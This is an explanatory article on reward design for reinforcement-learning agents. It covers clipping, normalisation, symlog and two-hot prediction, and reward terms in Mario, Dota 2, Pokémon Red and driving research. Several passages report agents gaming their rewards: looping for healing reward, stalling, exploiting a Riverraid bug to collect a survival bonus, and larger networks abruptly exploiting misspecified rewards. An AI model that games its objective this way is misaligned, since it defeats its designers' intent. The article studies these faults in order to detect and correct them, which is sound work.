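| DQN with Pop-Art | Little progress beyond Pong | Essentially failed |
| DQN with target compression | Some progress in Atlantis | Essentially failed |
| Spectral DQN | Much higher score | Beat the computer comfortably on average |

In easier versions of Ponglantis, target compression worked when Atlantis rewards were about 100 times as large as Pong rewards, while Pop-Art worked reliably only when they were about ten times as large. Pop-Art divides all targets by the same σ, so once the agent reaches Atlantis, the points from Pong have almost no effect on its training. When the researchers reversed the order of the two games, all three agents improved steadily.

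Few real games have such large jumps. In tests on six standard Atari games, Spectral DQN did noticeably better than both alternatives in Bowling, Chopper Command and Video Pinball, and showed no clear disadvantage in two others. It did worse than target compression in Centipede, where losing a life brings a stream of small rewards. Dann and Thangarajah suggest that the network had learned to associate small rewards with large ones, and so overestimated the return from dying.

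The method has 21 times as many outputs as DQN, and its results depend heavily on how its components are weighted in training. Weighting them by bucket size made the agent perform worse than one trained with target compression in both extreme games. Leaving out a correction for how much each component's targets vary was disastrous in four of the six standard games. Evidence that the method works also comes from only a few games.

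### Return normalisation

In PPO and other policy-gradient algorithms, the size of each policy update depends on the advantage, which is the return minus the value estimate. Larger rewards produce larger advantages, so these algorithms also need some way to control scale.

A common alternative to clipping is to divide every reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the returns. Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) did this in *DNA*, both for ordinary PPO and for their own version, which uses separate networks for policy and value. They also limited the normalised rewards to between −5 and +5, but these very rarely reached the limits, especially after the first million frames.

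Aitchison and Sweetser report that clipping had no advantage over normalisation for either PPO or DNA. On 57 Atari games, under settings close to Rainbow's but without clipping, PPO reached a median of 224 per cent of the human level and DNA 311 per cent, compared with 223 per cent for Rainbow. Rainbow differs from PPO and DNA in many other ways, so these figures show that a policy-gradient agent can do well without clipping, but not how much normalisation contributed. Aitchison and Sweetser add that Q-learning may still need clipping.

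Under stricter settings, DNA scored 187 in Bowling without demonstrations, far above the clipped agents from the previous section, but its 14,367 in Kangaroo was no better than their scores.

Dividing all rewards by the same number is harmless, but it changes their size relative to any bonus or penalty applied after the division. Aitchison and Sweetser subtracted 0.25 from the normalised reward when an agent repeated one action more than 100 times, because some agents got stuck. That penalty equals 10 points when the standard deviation of the returns is 40 points, and 1,000 points when the standard deviation grows to 4,000.

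The entropy bonus, which rewards random choices, raises the same issue. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, wanted their agent, DreamerV3, to use one entropy weight everywhere. They track the range S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, smooth it over time, and divide the advantages by

max(1, S)

Percentiles keep a few extraordinary episodes from shrinking the returns of all the others. The lower limit of 1 matters when rewards are rare, because the standard deviation is then close to zero and dividing by it would turn small estimation errors into large advantages. The drawback is that the method never enlarges small returns, so the entropy bonus has more influence in a game whose returns stay far below 1.

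### Symlog and two-hot prediction

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. It has to predict rewards and returns of unknown size. One of its tools is a logarithmic curve that also works for negative numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

The network learns to predict symlog(x), and the inverse, symexp, converts its predictions back to the original scale. Symlog compresses large numbers far more than h does.

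| Original value | Clipped | h, with ε = 0.01 | symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 55.0 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 199 | 9.2 |

Stronger compression causes more bias when outcomes are random. For example, if an outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 100, a network that learns the average symlog will convert it back to about 9, although the true mean is 50.

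DreamerV3 therefore uses two-hot prediction for rewards and returns, which can depend on chance. The network gives a probability for each of a fixed set of values, called bins, which are close together near zero and further apart away from it. Its prediction is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. To train on a return, the algorithm divides a weight of 1 between the two nearest bins. If those are 6.4 and 19.1, a return of 10 puts about 72 per cent of the weight on the first and 28 per cent on the second, so that their weighted average is 10.

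This removes the bias. If the return is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the trained network assigns half its probability to 0 and half to values around 100, so it predicts 50. The size of a correction depends on the errors in the probabilities, not on the values of the bins, so a return of 10,000 causes no larger correction than a return of 10.

However, the outermost bins lie at about ±485 million, so an extra probability of one in a million on the top bin raises the prediction by about 485. Hafner and colleagues found that untrained networks could predict large rewards, which could delay learning, so they start the output weights at zero. All bins then have equal probability, and the positive and negative values cancel out to give a prediction of zero.

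### A test of DreamerV3's devices in PPO

DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. It also includes many other changes, so this result doesn't show how much symlog, two-hot prediction or percentile scaling helped. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), Sullivan, Huang and colleagues added these three techniques and two others to PPO. They trained agents on all 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and on 35 simulated control tasks whose returns lie between 0 and 1,000.

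The devices made little difference to PPO's performance when rewards were clipped. They recovered most of the performance PPO lost when clipping was removed, but the agent still scored slightly below ordinary PPO with clipping.

Symlog accounted for most of the recovery. Adding it alone greatly improved PPO on raw rewards, and it was the only technique whose removal from the full set lowered the Atari scores. But it made results worse when the rewards were already clipped and when the researchers added it alone on the control tasks, so compression seems to hurt performance when the scale is already suitable.

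Two-hot prediction harmed PPO, even when combined with symlog. This is surprising because symlog alone has the stronger bias. One reason may be that PPO uses its value estimates differently from Q-learning. If PPO's estimate for a state is too low, the advantages of all actions in that state rise together, so their order can stay the same. In an agent that chooses actions by comparing value estimates, such errors can change which action it chooses. Sullivan and colleagues also found that the range and number of bins affected results in Breakout, so other settings might have worked better.

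The test is good evidence that clipping is hard to beat on average across Atari games. But the researchers compared median scores, and a median hardly changes when an agent improves greatly in only a few games. Those may be the games where maximizing clipped rewards doesn't achieve the real objective.

### What agents of 2025 and 2026 use

By 2021, according to Dann and Thangarajah, target compression had become the main method for handling raw rewards on Atari, and Agent57 was among the agents that used it. No single method has become standard in newer agents. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents MR.Q, which scales its rewards, and compares it with a version that doesn't. In the first 14 Atari games in alphabetical order, MR.Q scored higher with scaling in eight and without it in six. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in every game except Bowling, where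 MR.Q scored 78 points without scaling and 50 with it.

Other recent work still clips rewards, including Clark and colleagues' agent and the 2026 studies in the previous section. One of those studies, *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, also scales the bonus it adds to the average size of the clipped rewards in each training batch, so the bonus stays small in games where rewards are rare.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play. Dreamer 4 keeps two-hot prediction but no longer normalises returns, because its policy learns only from the sign of each advantage. Training makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely.

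This discards less information than taking the sign of each reward. In the previous section's choice between ten coins and a chest worth 50, the agent first adds up the rewards, so opening the chest has a positive advantage and collecting the coins a negative one. But the sign can mislead when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. Its average advantage is −1.1, but the sign is usually positive, so training may make the action more likely. Dreamer 4 reduces this risk by using value predictions, which average over some of the randomness, and by keeping the policy close to the behaviour in its recorded data.

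## What happens when several of these devices are used together?

Most game-playing agents learn from a reward that combines several devices, and devices that are safe on their own can conflict. For example, the size of a prize determines how large a survival bonus can safely be, and clipping changes that size.

### Clipping and a survival bonus in the corridor

In the corridor game, clipping the flag's reward from 10 to 1 is harmless on its own. So is a survival bonus of 0.05 per step, because waiting becomes the better strategy only above about 0.101. But that threshold is proportional to the flag's reward, so clipping lowers it to about 0.01, and with the 0.05 bonus the best strategy is then to wait forever.

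The program can clip before or after it adds the bonus, and the choice can matter a great deal.

| How the program computes the reward | Ordinary step | Step onto the flag | Return from walking to the flag | Return from waiting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the bonus, no clipping | 0.05 | 10.05 | 9.61 | 5 |
| Clip to ±1, then add the bonus | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 5 |
| Add the bonus, then clip to ±1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.35 | 5 |
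| Add the bonus, then keep only the sign | 1 | 1 | 9.56 | 100 |

The 2013 version of DQN used the rule in the last row, which makes any bonus as large as the reward for reaching the flag, so no bonus is small enough to be safe.

Penalties raise the same problem. Suppose an agent collects a prize of 10 and loses a life on the same step, with a death penalty of 5. If the program clips the prize to 1 before subtracting the penalty, the step earns 1 − 5 = −4, and the penalty is five times as large as the clipped prize. If it subtracts the penalty first, the total is 5, which it then clips to 1, the same reward the agent would have received for the prize without dying.

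When a reward is the sum of many terms, the right weight for a term can be hard to find. *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (2019) describes a walking agent with a seven-term reward. The researchers tried to add a bonus for bending the knees to this reward. The agent got stuck with its knees constantly bent when the weight was high and ignored the bonus when it was low, so they removed it.

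### How the discount factor sets the balance

Changing the discount factor γ can change the best policy even if every reward weight stays the same, because γ affects small frequent rewards and a distant win differently. For example, a player might have to choose between collecting a small reward on every step forever and giving that up to spend 1,000 steps reaching a win worth 100, which ends the game.

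| γ | Largest reward per step worth giving up for the win |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.037 |
| 0.9999 | 0.009 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a distant win adds almost nothing to the return. Raising γ to 0.9999 preserves most of the win's value, but the small rewards then add up over a much longer period. The win's value is largest relative to the total of the small rewards when 1/(1 − γ) is about the number of steps needed to reach the win.

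A designer can also give each term its own discount factor. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained a PPO agent that estimated its future score and its future curiosity reward separately, then added the two estimates. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising it for curiosity as well made performance worse.

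Curiosity rewards also continued to count after the game was over, so that the agent would not avoid risky exploration too much. Score rewards stopped counting when the game ended, because an agent could otherwise collect an early reward, end the game on purpose and repeat this forever.

### Super Mario Bros.

The gym-super-mario-bros package connects learning programs to the original Nintendo game. According to its PyPI page, *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the objective is to move as far right as possible, as fast as possible, without dying, and the reward has three terms.

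| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal movement | +1 per unit to the right, −1 per unit to the left | To reward progress |
| Game clock | −1 per tick | To stop the agent from standing still |
| Death | −15 | To make the agent avoid dying |

The program adds the terms and clips the sum to the range −15 to 15. It gives no separate reward for reaching the flag at the end of a level.

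The penalty for moving left prevents loops. The time penalty discourages standing still, a problem that *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping* (2018) illustrates with a different reward. That paper's simplest method learned a reward from recorded play, and Mario could collect it by staying at the start, where no enemies appear until he moves.

However, the clock penalty and the death penalty can conflict. Before discounting, an agent that can't get past an obstacle loses more by standing in front of it for 16 ticks than by dying at once. The time penalty and the pit in the corridor create the same conflict, but a skilled agent that stays alive can still earn reward from the rest of the level.

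The clipping range is wide enough to keep the full death penalty. If a designer used the package with a program that also clips rewards to ±1, as many Atari programs do, one step to the right would give a reward of 1, while dying and standing still for one tick would each give −1.

Researchers who add their own reward terms also have to consider the range. *Personalized Path Recourse for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) trains an agent to seek coins by adding 100 per coin to the capped reward, so one coin outweighs six death penalties. If the researchers had capped the reward after adding the coin term, no step could have earned more than 15.

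Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario* reports movement, time, death, coins and enemies as five separate numbers instead of combining them in a fixed sum. It sets the death penalty at 25 instead of 15, so two studies that use a "standard" Mario reward may be using different rewards.

The progress reward may matter less than it seems. *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016) trained DQN on a Super Mario game for the SNES with and without a bonus for moving right. Both agents finished the level, though the one with the bonus learned significantly faster. The paper explains that the other agent could also learn to move right because coins and enemies, which earn points in the game itself, tend to appear to Mario's right.

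Ponnock and Ho (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, tested a different combination on their own simplified copy of the first level. Their agents received 100 for reaching the flag, −50 for dying, 0.5 for each step right and −0.1 for standing still. The agents could not move left, which ruled out loops without any change to the reward. A second version of the level added 1 for breaking a brick and 3 for hitting a question block. A third added enemies and gave 5 for each one stomped.

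Ponnock and Ho chose the reward for moving right so that crossing the level would earn about 49.5, roughly half as much as the flag. But an agent that won every game on the first version, which has no blocks or enemies, had an average return of 193.9, so movement must have earned about 94, nearly as much as the flag. Discounting further reduces the flag's value relative to movement. If the level takes about 200 steps, at their γ of 0.99 the flag is worth about 14 at the start and the movement rewards about 43.

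The table shows each agent's win rate at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The first three agents store their estimates in lookup tables.

| Agent | No blocks or enemies | Blocks | Blocks and enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 98.8% | 98.9% | 86.5% |
| SARSA | 100.0% | 99.8% | 84.4% |
| Monte Carlo | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| DQN | 10.6% | 93.4% | 76.4% |

The reward that worked for the tabular agents failed for DQN on the simplest version. Ponnock and Ho attribute this to deaths filling DQN's stored experience, which left too few positive examples, and say the block rewards corrected the problem. Their explanation is plausible, but the second version also let the agent observe nearby blocks, while the first gave it only Mario's position and the phase of his jump. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the added rewards from that of the added information.

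When enemies were present, DQN stomped on 1.4 enemies per game, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 for the other agents. Ponnock and Ho attribute this to the death penalty, which is ten times the reward for a stomp. At that ratio, an attack must succeed about 91 per cent of the time to be worthwhile, even before counting the rewards lost by dying. But nobody tested this explanation by training DQN with a smaller penalty.

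The total reward was also a poor predictor of winning. On the full level, Monte Carlo and Q-learning had almost the same average return (173.9 and 173.3), but Monte Carlo's win rate was 8 percentage points higher.

### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions in April 2019, makes roughly 20,000 decisions in a typical game of about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to maximise the agent's chance of winning, but trained it with PPO on a reward with about 20 terms.

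| Event | Weight | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | To reward the true objective |
| Destroying buildings | 2.25 to 4.5 for a tower, 2.25 for a shrine, 6 for barracks | To reward progress towards the enemy's base |
| Changes in the ancient's health | 5 for its full health | To reward the final stage of an attack |
| Unlocking "megas", a stronger kind of troops | 4 | To reward a lasting advantage |
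| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | To encourage a difficult but useful fight |
| Gaining gold or experience | 0.006 per unit of gold, 0.002 per point of experience | To build up the hero's strength |
| Spending gold without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | To encourage buying items directly |
| Changes in health or mana, which powers abilities | 2 and 0.75 for a full bar | To conserve both |
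| Losing a hero or the courier that carries items | −1 and −2 | To discourage careless losses |
| Killing an enemy hero, or landing the last hit on a unit | −0.6 and −0.16 | To offset part of the gold and experience gained |
| Denying the enemy a kill | 0.15 | To limit the enemy's income |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | To spread the heroes out |

The negative reward for killing an enemy corrects an overlap between reward terms. A kill already brings a lot of gold and experience, and the agent receives rewards for both. The negative reward makes the total smaller but keeps it positive.

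The health term avoids a loop in the same way as Mario's movement term, because damage subtracts as much reward as recovery adds. A small loss of health near death subtracts about five times as much as the same loss near full health, so the term works as a gradual death penalty.

Three further rules change these rewards before the agent learns from them. One subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams gather gold at the same rate, they earn nothing from it, and a survival bonus would cancel out in the same way. This matters in self-play, where an agent trains mainly against copies of itself and both sides might otherwise earn reward from a long, peaceful game.

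The second rule multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes become much stronger during a game and earn far more reward near the end, so without this rule learning would concentrate on the late game. The rule also makes winning relatively more important as the game goes on. Destroying barracks has a weight of 6 but earns only about 0.6 after 45 minutes, while a win still earns 5.

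The third rule, "team spirit", sets how much the heroes share. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

At a τ of 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and at 1, all five receive the average. If one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, a τ of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. Sharing rewards fits the objective but makes it harder for a hero to learn which of its own actions helped. In tests of early training, a τ of 0 worked best at first and 0.5 worked best somewhat later. OpenAI eventually raised τ to 1.

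The discount factor strongly affected how far the agent looked beyond these intermediate rewards. Berner and colleagues express it as a horizon, the length of a step divided by 1 − γ. A win 20 minutes away is worth about 0.006 with a three-minute horizon, the same as one unit of gold now, and about 0.9 with a 12-minute horizon. When they continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more games, up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes.

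The combination still produced some unwanted behaviour. At one stage all five heroes stayed together in one part of the map and fought whoever came, which earned more in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to areas at random and penalising them for being in the wrong one. A later comparison showed little benefit from these assignments, so the agent might have stopped grouping its heroes this way without them.

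A team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero raised its win rate against the unchanged version to about 55 per cent, while the shaped reward stayed about the same. This is more direct evidence that the reward differed from the objective. Berner and colleagues believe training had not produced the improvement because it barely changed the reward.

Team spirit may also have interacted with the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that a hero drops on death and an enemy can pick up. In a second training run, agents got worse once they began to use the item, but kept improving when OpenAI banned it. The original run did not have this problem, perhaps because OpenAI introduced the item only after raising τ to 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too variable for the agent to predict, but they did not test this explanation.

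They tested training on wins and losses alone in a small-scale run with a horizon of one hour instead of three minutes. The agent reached a skill rating of 155. On the same scale, random play rates 0, a hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the champions 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger player wins about 80 per cent of games. The agent learned much more slowly than one trained with the shaped reward and played the opening less well, but it learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

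So the shaped reward wasn't necessary for learning to play competently, at least with this much computing power. Nobody continued that run at full scale, so it is unknown whether rewarding only wins could produce a champion. It is also unknown which of the event rewards mattered, because the team did not report separate tests of most of them. The team chose these rewards at the start from its knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterward.

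### Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, the player explores a large world, catches creatures and trains them to fight. Peter Whidden's video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) made the game a popular test for reinforcement learning. Whidden rewarded the agent partly for the combined level of the Pokémon in its party. According to HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours*, the agent once put a Pokémon into storage by pressing buttons in a Pokémon Center, where players heal and store their Pokémon. The combined level fell sharply, and the agent avoided the whole building in later games.

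The level term was meant to reward progress, but it punished a harmless action and kept the agent away from a place it needed to heal. Rewarding only a new highest total, as the Sonic researchers did with distance, would have removed the penalty.

Whidden later worked with Pleines on a version with four terms, which Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*.

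| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Events, such as trainer battles and steps in the story | +2 each | To guide the agent through the story |
| Exploration | +0.005 for each new position in an episode | To get the agent to travel |
| Healing | 2.5 times the fraction of health restored to each Pokémon | To encourage healing and levelling up |
| Levels | 0.5 per level up to a combined 22, then 0.125 | To encourage training and catching Pokémon, but not endless easy fights |

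Unlike OpenAI, they removed some reward terms one at a time. They trained each version five times. The game had seven milestones up to the end of Cerulean, the city with the second gym. Brock and Misty lead the first two gyms.

| Version | Average milestones | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean | Beat Misty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 27% |
| No level reward | 4.60 | 95% | 79% | 31% |
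| No healing reward | 3.94 | 99% | 91% | 7% |
| No exploration reward | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exploration reward × 10 | 1.04 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The exploration reward has the clearest effect. Without it, the agent visited only about 35 positions. When the reward was ten times larger, an event was worth only 40 new positions instead of 400, and the agent avoided battles and menus to save steps for exploring.

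Removing the level reward hardly changed the level of the agent's strongest Pokémon, but it cut the average party size from 3.5 to 1.6. The reward evidently encouraged the agent to catch more Pokémon. It's not clear that this helped the agent advance, since the difference in milestones was small compared with the variation between runs.

The healing reward caused the most striking loop. It adds reward for health gained but, unlike the corresponding term in Dota 2, subtracts none for health lost. The baseline agent started with a Pokémon called Squirtle and mostly avoided the loop. An agent that started with Bulbasaur, which can drain health from its opponent, learned to fight wild Zubats, which can drain it back. The battles were almost endless, and the agent averaged 399 heals per episode, compared with 13 for the baseline. The Bulbasaur agent never reached Cerulean with the healing reward,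 but did so in 26 per cent of episodes without it.

Without the healing reward, however, the agent almost never visited Pokémon Centers, whereas the baseline agent visited them about 19 times per episode. The agent without the reward therefore had to walk much further after a defeat, because the game returns the player to the last Center visited. The healing reward corrected the kind of avoidance Whidden had observed, but introduced a loop that depended on the starting Pokémon.

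Discounting produced another unwanted choice. When agents could choose their first Pokémon, they consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, because Charmander takes one or two fewer button presses to reach and its reward comes sooner. At the γ of 0.997 that Pleines and colleagues used, delaying an event reward by one step reduces its value by 0.006. The discounted reward for beating Brock 3,000 steps later is only about 0.0002, so the agent has almost no reason to prepare for him.

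Giving every event the same reward may also explain why agents often skipped Misty. An optional conversation can earn as much as a gym badge, and Misty is hard to beat. Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need a larger reward, but they did not test one. They also didn't remove the event reward by itself or vary two weights together, so their experiments provide little evidence of how the terms interact.

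Mudireddy and Patibandla (*PokeRL*, 2026) tried to suppress loops with penalties while training agents on the first few tasks in the same game. Their reward includes 1 for each new tile, 10 for moving to a new map and 20 for reaching tall grass, but also 0.2 times the distance moved on each step. This last term rewards an agent for pacing between two tiles. They kept the term and added penalties for revisiting tiles and repeating actions. Large penalties made training collapse, so they reduced the penalties to between 0.02 and 0.2.

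The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent. But Mudireddy and Patibandla counted an episode as having a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or repeated action patterns too often, and the penalties discourage both behaviours. The fall therefore shows that the agent responded to the penalties, not that it played better. With the full system, the agent left the house in about 65 per cent of episodes and won its first battle in about half, but they report no success rates without the penalties.

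## How can a designer find and correct a distorting reward?

A designer can find many distortions before training by calculating the return that the reward function would give for possible sequences of play. Other distortions appear only once an agent starts to learn. To find those, the designer needs to log each reward term separately, test the effect of removing terms one at a time, and have someone watch the agent play.

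### Comparing returns before training

The easiest check is to calculate the returns of a few obviously bad policies, such as waiting, quitting and looping, and compare them with the return of the intended behaviour. If a bad policy earns more, better training will only help the agent find it sooner.

Suppose the designer of the corridor game keeps the reward of 10 for the flag, adds 0.3 for every step right and subtracts 0.1 on every step.

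| Behaviour | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99, each step's total clipped to ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the flag | 11.0 | 11.9 | 2.6 |
| Wait forever | −10 | −100 | −10 |
| Jump into the pit | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Step right and left forever | 5.1 | 50.1 | 5.1 |

The reward passes the check at a γ of 0.99 but fails badly at 0.999, because each round trip earns a net 0.1 and the agent gives weight to about ten times as many of them. Clipping also makes looping the better choice, because it shrinks the reward for the flag. The designer therefore has to use the training program's exact discount factor and clipping rule, and repeat the calculation whenever either changes. A reward with a time penalty also needs a separate calculation for longer levels.

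If a game is too complicated to work out on paper, the designer can write short scripts that press nothing, run into the first enemy or pace back and forth, then add up the rewards each one receives in the game.

A designer can also compare many pairs of recorded play at once. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes a metric for how closely a person's preferences between sets of trajectories (recorded sequences of play) match the preferences implied by the reward. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

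### Crashing and standing still

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied similar checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for cars. They studied ten in detail, usually by writing to the authors. One test compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns, without discounting, for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the car that crashed had the higher return.

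They then asked how much risk each reward would accept. If p is the chance of completing a trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(completed trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. Suppose staying parked earns 0, a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns −90. The two sides are equal when p is 0.9, so the best policy is to drive even if the car crashes on almost one trip in ten, or about once every 95 kilometres.

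Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. The test doesn't show how often the trained cars actually crashed.

A designer can also check whether a reward mixes shaping with the true objective. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true objective. They also recommend looking for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice, as with kills in Dota 2.

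Readers often can't run these checks themselves. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length.

### What experts do when they design a reward

In all eight driving papers whose authors described their design process, they had designed the reward by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a small game. The participants were 22 graduate students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher from four American research universities, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning.

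In the game Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The objective is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

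Booth and colleagues counted a reward as valid if the best policy under it did as well on the objective as the best policy under the objective. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. This meant that 53 per cent of participants had submitted a reward that failed in at least some layouts.

One participant's reward shows how this happens.

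| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the participant's ranking of the four conditions from worst to best seems reasonable. The agent collects 0.3 per step by staying, which works like a survival bonus for standing still. If it leaves for food nine steps away, it has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and it loses 1 per step while both hungry and thirsty.

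Most participants (83 per cent) judged how good each condition was in itself, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Calculating the return from drinking forever would have exposed the mistake. Nearly all (97 per cent) also added guidance to the reward, but every available algorithm could learn from the objective alone, so designers should try the plain objective first.

Trial and error can also produce a reward that suits only one algorithm. One participant tried a reward under which a Double DQN agent spent about 28 steps per episode without hunger, then submitted one under which it spent only about 0.2. Booth and colleagues found such overfitting in 15 of the 22 participants they could assess. They defined it broadly, counting anyone who had tried a reward that did much better than the final choice with any of three standard algorithms, even if the final choice worked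 well with the participant's own algorithm and settings.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. For each discount factor, they ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the objective. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. These results come from one tiny game, but they are a good reason to retest a reward after changing the algorithm or its settings.

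### Records, removals and recordings

During training, a designer can't detect a distortion from the total reward alone, because it can rise while play gets worse. The designer needs to separately record the true objective, the unclipped game score, the total from each reward term, and how long each episode lasted and why it ended.

| What the records show | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Episodes get longer and the survival bonus rises, but the objective doesn't | Stalling |
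| Episodes get shorter and the total reward rises, but the agent doesn't win more often | Quitting |
| The progress reward exceeds what one trip to the goal could earn | Looping |
| The agent collects more rewards, but the unclipped score falls | Clipping favours small rewards |

In the corridor example above, one trip to the flag earns at most 3 from the progress term before discounting. If the record shows 15, the agent is repeating part of the route.

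Some evidence for recording each reward term separately comes from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system in which a language model writes the rewards. The model normally received a history of every reward term during training. When it received only the overall task score, the average result on one set of robot tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. People may use the information differently, but they also can't tell from a single low score which term to change.

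The designer then removes one term at a time, retrains, and compares the agents on the true objective. Their total rewards are not comparable, because each agent learned from a different reward. Each version needs several training runs, since chance alone can produce large differences.

Removing one term at a time can mislead the designer when the terms depend on each other. In the corridor example, looping earns a return of 15.1 without the time penalty, while walking to the flag earns only 12.0. The penalty looks essential in this test, but it is needed only to stop the loop that the progress reward creates. With both terms removed, the best player walks straight to the flag. If removing a term makes play much worse, the designer should also try removing it together with the term it may be correcting.

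Recordings of play show behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Knox and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether the reward is responsible for odd behaviour in a recording. The designer estimates the return of the recorded play, then changes the play just enough to remove the bad behaviour and estimates the return again. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. If the edited version does, the agent may simply have failed to learn, and changing the reward may not help.

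Recording play in situations that look easy can also help reveal a faulty reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that picks test environments likely to expose such faults. In simulated driving, it helped recover a good reward better than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one of the revealing scenes, the reward led the automated car to crash on a fairly empty road with two other cars.

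### When a stronger agent suddenly behaves differently

A reward that passes these tests with a small agent can still fail with a larger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river. Some of the rewards gave an outcome the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured traffic in only part of the road network. The researchers trained agents on these rewards and scored them on the true one. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

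In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those, behaviour changed abruptly as it fell. In one traffic simulation, the faulty reward favoured high average speed, while the true objective included short journeys. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto a highway with little disruption, but larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, which let the more numerous cars on the highway go faster.

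The faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agent ended up doing harm. Checking only this correlation would have given a designer little warning.

Survival bonuses had mixed results in Riverraid. The researchers rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so the survival reward worked as intended. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them collect the survival reward without flying.

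Longer training can have the same effect as a larger network. In another Riverraid test, the true reward was for surviving and moving smoothly, but the agent was trained on a faulty reward that gave too little weight to smoothness. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. Designers should repeat their tests at the full network size and training length, and save versions of the agent during training so they can go back to an earlier one.

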